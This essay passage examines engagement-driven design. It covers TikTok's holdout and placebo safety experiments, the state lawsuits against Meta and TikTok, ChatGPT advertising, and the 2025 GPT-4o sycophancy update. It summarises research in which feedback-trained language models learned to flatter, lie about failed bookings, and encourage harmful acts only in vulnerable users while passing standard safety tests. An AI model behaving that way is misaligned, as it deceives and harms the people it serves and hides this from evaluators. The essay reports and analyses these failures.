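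New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to her existing lawsuit on 31 August, and the amended complaint became public on 7 October. Carville and Mekelburg report in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests still get the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The company added that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work.

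Holdout groups are standard, and Facebook once used one to test its quality ranking. TikTok gave the safer feed to 90% of its users before it knew how this would affect engagement, which suggests it was prepared to lose some. But it chose not to protect the remaining users from material it already considered harmful enough to act on.

It is also hard to justify such a large group as a safety check. If half of users open the app on a given day, a group of 15 million is large enough to detect a relative change of about 0.1% in that share, by the first section's rule of thumb. Detecting a 1% change would take about a hundredth as many people. If TikTok wanted to know only whether the safer feed caused a serious loss of users, it could have left almost all of the 15 million protected.

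The complaint also describes three experiments in 2023 in which TikTok gave some users a placebo version of Algo Refresh, a button that resets a person's recommendations. The placebo appeared to work but reset nothing. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* reports more than 63,000 placements in the placebo groups, though the same person may be counted more than once.

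People who press the reset button are probably unhappy with their feed, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. If half of them get a real reset and half get a placebo that does nothing, any difference between the groups comes from the reset. TikTok measured the difference in time spent and advertising revenue. A product manager objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control, while a colleague defended it as a common way of testing products.

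An older document describes a TikTok prompt that appeared after 60 minutes of use in a day. In tests, it cut average use from about 108.5 minutes to 107 (1.4%). NPR's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and said the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage. The passage was blacked out in a Kentucky complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio could read it by copying and pasting the text. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, according to NPR's *TikTok executives know about app’s effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

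### How much the documents prove

TikTok's objection deserves some weight, because plaintiffs choose which of a company's many documents to show. They can also overstate what those documents show, as in the Kentucky complaint. TikTok had found that people form a habit after 260 videos. State investigators multiplied this by eight seconds, the length of some very short videos, and concluded that an average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. They treated a habit as an addiction and used a length shorter than that of most videos.

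News reports can also distort a document. According to WSKG, an internal Meta paper showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps. Michigan Public describes the comparison as one between Instagram and competing apps, rather than between age groups.

Remarks by employees are weaker evidence than records of decisions. A Meta researcher wrote in an internal chat that Instagram "is a drug" and "we're basically pushers", which shows that an employee was worried but doesn't establish company policy. Staff may also be right about a danger that management sincerely doubts. Zuckerberg's emails on time spent are stronger evidence because he could set the goals, and so is the design of TikTok's experiments because TikTok ran them.

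Many of these disputes remain unresolved because settlements end cases before a jury hears both sides. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) draws on employees' sworn testimony that no jury has yet heard. It reports that TikTok held back from surveying its users' ages because it might have had to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. TikTok calls the story's claims "cherry-picked at the behest of trial lawyers". If the account is accurate, TikTok avoided measuring who was at risk.

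The records indicate that Meta and YouTube deliberately tried to increase the time users spent on their platforms in the mid-2010s. By 2019 at the latest, Meta knew that some users felt unable to control their use. Nothing in the records suggests that executives wanted people to suffer, and the companies did add safeguards. But when staff proposed to find out whether particular features were to blame, lost engagement counted as a reason against doing so. This is closer to accepting a side effect than to being misled by a metric.

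### Settlements and laws that address the feed

The first federal trial brought by states opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, reports that Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's culture put user numbers before child safety. Mosseri defended the company's record. On 26 August, before a verdict, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of this depends on rivals accepting similar terms.

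The guaranteed $12 billion is spread over ten years and averages about 0.6% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The changes to the product may matter more. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, which is much stricter than TikTok's prompt. But the limit does not change what the feed maximises during those two hours.

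Only one term of Meta's settlement over teenagers' social media use concerns ranking. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed that Meta does not personalise, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Few are likely to choose it, since hardly anyone hid like counts when Meta made that optional. The settlement hides like counts from teenagers by default but keeps the personalised feed as the default, and it does not address infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but Jeff Allen, who found Twitter's ranking weights in 2023, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. The agreement still needed a federal court's approval when the parties announced it.

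TikTok faces suits from at least 27 states and settled with Alabama in September. A rural Kentucky school district, the first due for a federal trial, settled with all four companies for $27 million, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*. Districts in Charleston and Tucson are next in line for trial.

Some governments restrict who may use social media. Australia bars people under 16 and Florida bars those under 14, although trade groups are challenging Florida's law. Other governments regulate the feed. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define these mainly as feeds that use information about the user to select posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual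 turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender broke the act. TikTok disputed the finding.

These laws limit the data a ranking may use, or the features around it, but do not prohibit platforms from using time spent as a target. A platform could comply by showing every teenager the most popular videos, as YouTube once did for everyone, and still choose design changes by how much time they add.

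## Chat assistants that recommend products and show advertisements

Lawmakers wrote these rules for feeds of posts and videos. A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT does a similar job without a feed when someone asks which running shoes to buy for under $100 and it names three out of thousands. It also acts as a recommender when it ends an answer by offering to draw up a training plan, because that is a suggestion to keep talking.

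A feed can only choose among what other people have made, whereas an assistant writes its own suggestions and can word them for one person. YouTube creators had to discover that misleading thumbnails raised views, but training alone can lead an assistant to use phrases that raise its target metric.

A company could tune a chat assistant's product recommendations to several metrics. Thumbs-up ratings show how users felt at the time, but not whether a recommended pair of shoes fitted. Return visits cover a longer period, but a user may come back because the first answer didn't work. Purchases show that a recommendation persuaded someone, even if it was a bad one.

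Advertising revenue per user could also reward bad answers. Suppose an assistant shows one advertisement under each answer, and a user wants to fix a dripping tap. If a vague answer leads the user to ask three more questions, the user sees four advertisements they might click, instead of the one they would see with a complete answer. Bing's ranking bug raised revenue per user in much the same way.

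### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had problems with training on user ratings before ChatGPT had any advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores a model's answers with reward signals for whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

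The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62, but if they have 50%, the flattering one does, 0.70 to 0.65. These weights act during training, unlike those in X's ranking formula, so OpenAI has to retrain the model or go back to an old one to undo their effect.

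The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so people outside the company cannot tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

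The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as a reward in training the update. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on those ratings. The testers' impressions were vaguer but independent of the reward.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, puts the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week.

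OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' judgement more weight, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps if people tire of flattery, but some may come to depend on it and report being satisfied for years.

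*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* includes reactions from several former OpenAI employees. One of them, Ryan Lowe, thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI argues that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but this supports using negative ratings more than positive ones.

### What models learn from simulated users

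Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied what happens when ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, then had the new version talk to the simulated users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

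| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | Advice that led to the step, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the dangers |
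| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Not everyone in therapy-like conversations can realistically be expected to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice.

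This happens because harmful encouragement can raise the overall approval rate when only vulnerable users receive it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 5% and 90%. The overall approval rate is 78.8% if everyone gets good advice, 6.7% if everyone gets harmful encouragement, and 80.2% if only the vulnerable users get harmful encouragement. The gain over good advice for everyone is small, but training pushes the model towards it as long as the model can tell the two groups apart. The result also held without an explicit description of gullibility.

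Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but reduced the harm only slightly. The team also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying about failed bookings to subtly discouraging people from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

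The experimenters chose the 2% figure, and it does not estimate how many real people are vulnerable. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up in which people enjoy their harmful first step is unrealistic. The model also planned over only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slow changes in taste that worry critics of feeds. It does show that a rating can reward deception without anyone intending it.

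A company can also bias an assistant on purpose with an instruction, such as a line in a shop's system prompt telling the assistant to name the shop's own brand first. An engineer can find and delete that line, and can measure its effect by asking the same questions with and without it. A preference that a model has learned from purchases or ratings does not appear in any instruction, so a tester has to compare the model with an earlier version, and may miss the preference if it affects only some users. The behaviour in this experiment was learned. At OpenAI, a new system prompt reduced the sycophancy, but the company still had to withdraw the model.

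### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and began showing them in the United States on 9 February. By late March, the advertisements had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI was extending the service to 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). ChatGPT then had over 1.2 billion weekly users.

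Advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI shows none on more expensive plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that people on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. In October the company introduced a larger visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. It has also been testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

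Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how OpenAI selects advertisements for ChatGPT. A separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand, the query might be for hiking shoes. With personalisation on, the orchestrator also considers past conversations. The system uses the queries to retrieve candidate advertisements, then filters and scores them. An auction among the best candidates decides the winner and the price.

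OpenAI says it trained the orchestrator to assess first whether an advertisement would be useful to the user, and only then its value to the advertiser (AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*). The system can also return no advertisement. This ordering resembles Bing's practice of pursuing revenue only where it didn't harm users. It protects users only if OpenAI measures usefulness by something other than clicks, because clicks also generate the revenue that the usefulness test is supposed to constrain.

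In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This gives OpenAI a business reason to keep advertisements relevant, because Google found that people who see poor ones learn to stop clicking.

The same post puts advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and weekly users at more than a billion. That is less than $1 per user per year, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* mentions a revenue target of $2.5 billion for the advertising business. OpenAI can meet that target partly by reaching more people, but it also has to earn more from each user, through more advertisements, higher advertising prices or more clicks.

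### What OpenAI promises and what outsiders can check

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements do not influence answers, which it says it optimises for "what's most helpful to you". It also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The company says it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

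That last promise rules out YouTube's old target, but a company can avoid optimizing for time spent and still reward return visits or the number of messages. It is also unclear whether the promise covers decisions about what to launch. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests.

According to OpenAI's help page, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. If so, no advertiser can pay for a mention in an answer. But if OpenAI tested two versions of the chat model and kept the one with higher revenue per user, that version might turn more conversations towards shopping, even if the chat and advertising systems never exchanged data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it chooses models this way, and its promise to optimise answers for helpfulness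 should rule it out.

Some of OpenAI's limits on advertisements have already become more complicated. In January, the company planned to keep advertisements away from topics such as mental health. By the autumn, one of its engineers had told AdExchanger that the system distinguishes between people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, and people wanting to learn about mental illness, who might see them. The original plan covered only logged-in adults, but the help page now has a rule for advertisements shown to people who are not logged in.

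Outsiders can see whether an advertisement has a label and where it appears, and a panel shows users why they got it. Advertisers see totals such as clicks, spending and purchases, but not the conversations or the orchestrator's queries, and OpenAI told Adweek that they should not expect to see these. This protects users' privacy but prevents advertisers from checking how the system matched their advertisements. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labels are not enough because, without access to the training data, users cannot tell whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers to favour a product.

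Researchers could still test for crude favouritism by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise. They could compare how often it names that brand with how often it names brands that never advertise. If it names a brand in 20% of answers, detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,400 answers in each period, by the first section's rule of thumb. The comparison brands are needed because OpenAI may update the model between the two periods, which could also change how often it names a brand. Such a test would probably miss favouritism aimed at a few susceptible users, the pattern that Williams and colleagues found with therapy advice.

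### Anthropic's refusal of advertising

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, says that its assistant Claude will stay free of advertisements. AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports Anthropic's argument that conversations with an assistant should be a "place to think", especially when they involve long reasoning or sensitive subjects. Anthropic promoted the policy in Super Bowl commercials in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their own advice to promote products. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Benji Shomair, who runs monetisation at OpenAI, called the commercials funny but said they did not reflect how ChatGPT works.

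A company that shows no advertisements has no reason to make its assistant favor a sponsor's shoes or stretch an answer over four messages to get clicks. Users can also check this policy more easily than OpenAI's, since they would notice if advertisements appeared. But a company that depends on subscriptions still needs people to come back and renew, as Netflix does, and can still train its models on ratings. GPT-4o, for example, became sycophantic more than nine months before ChatGPT showed its first advertisement.
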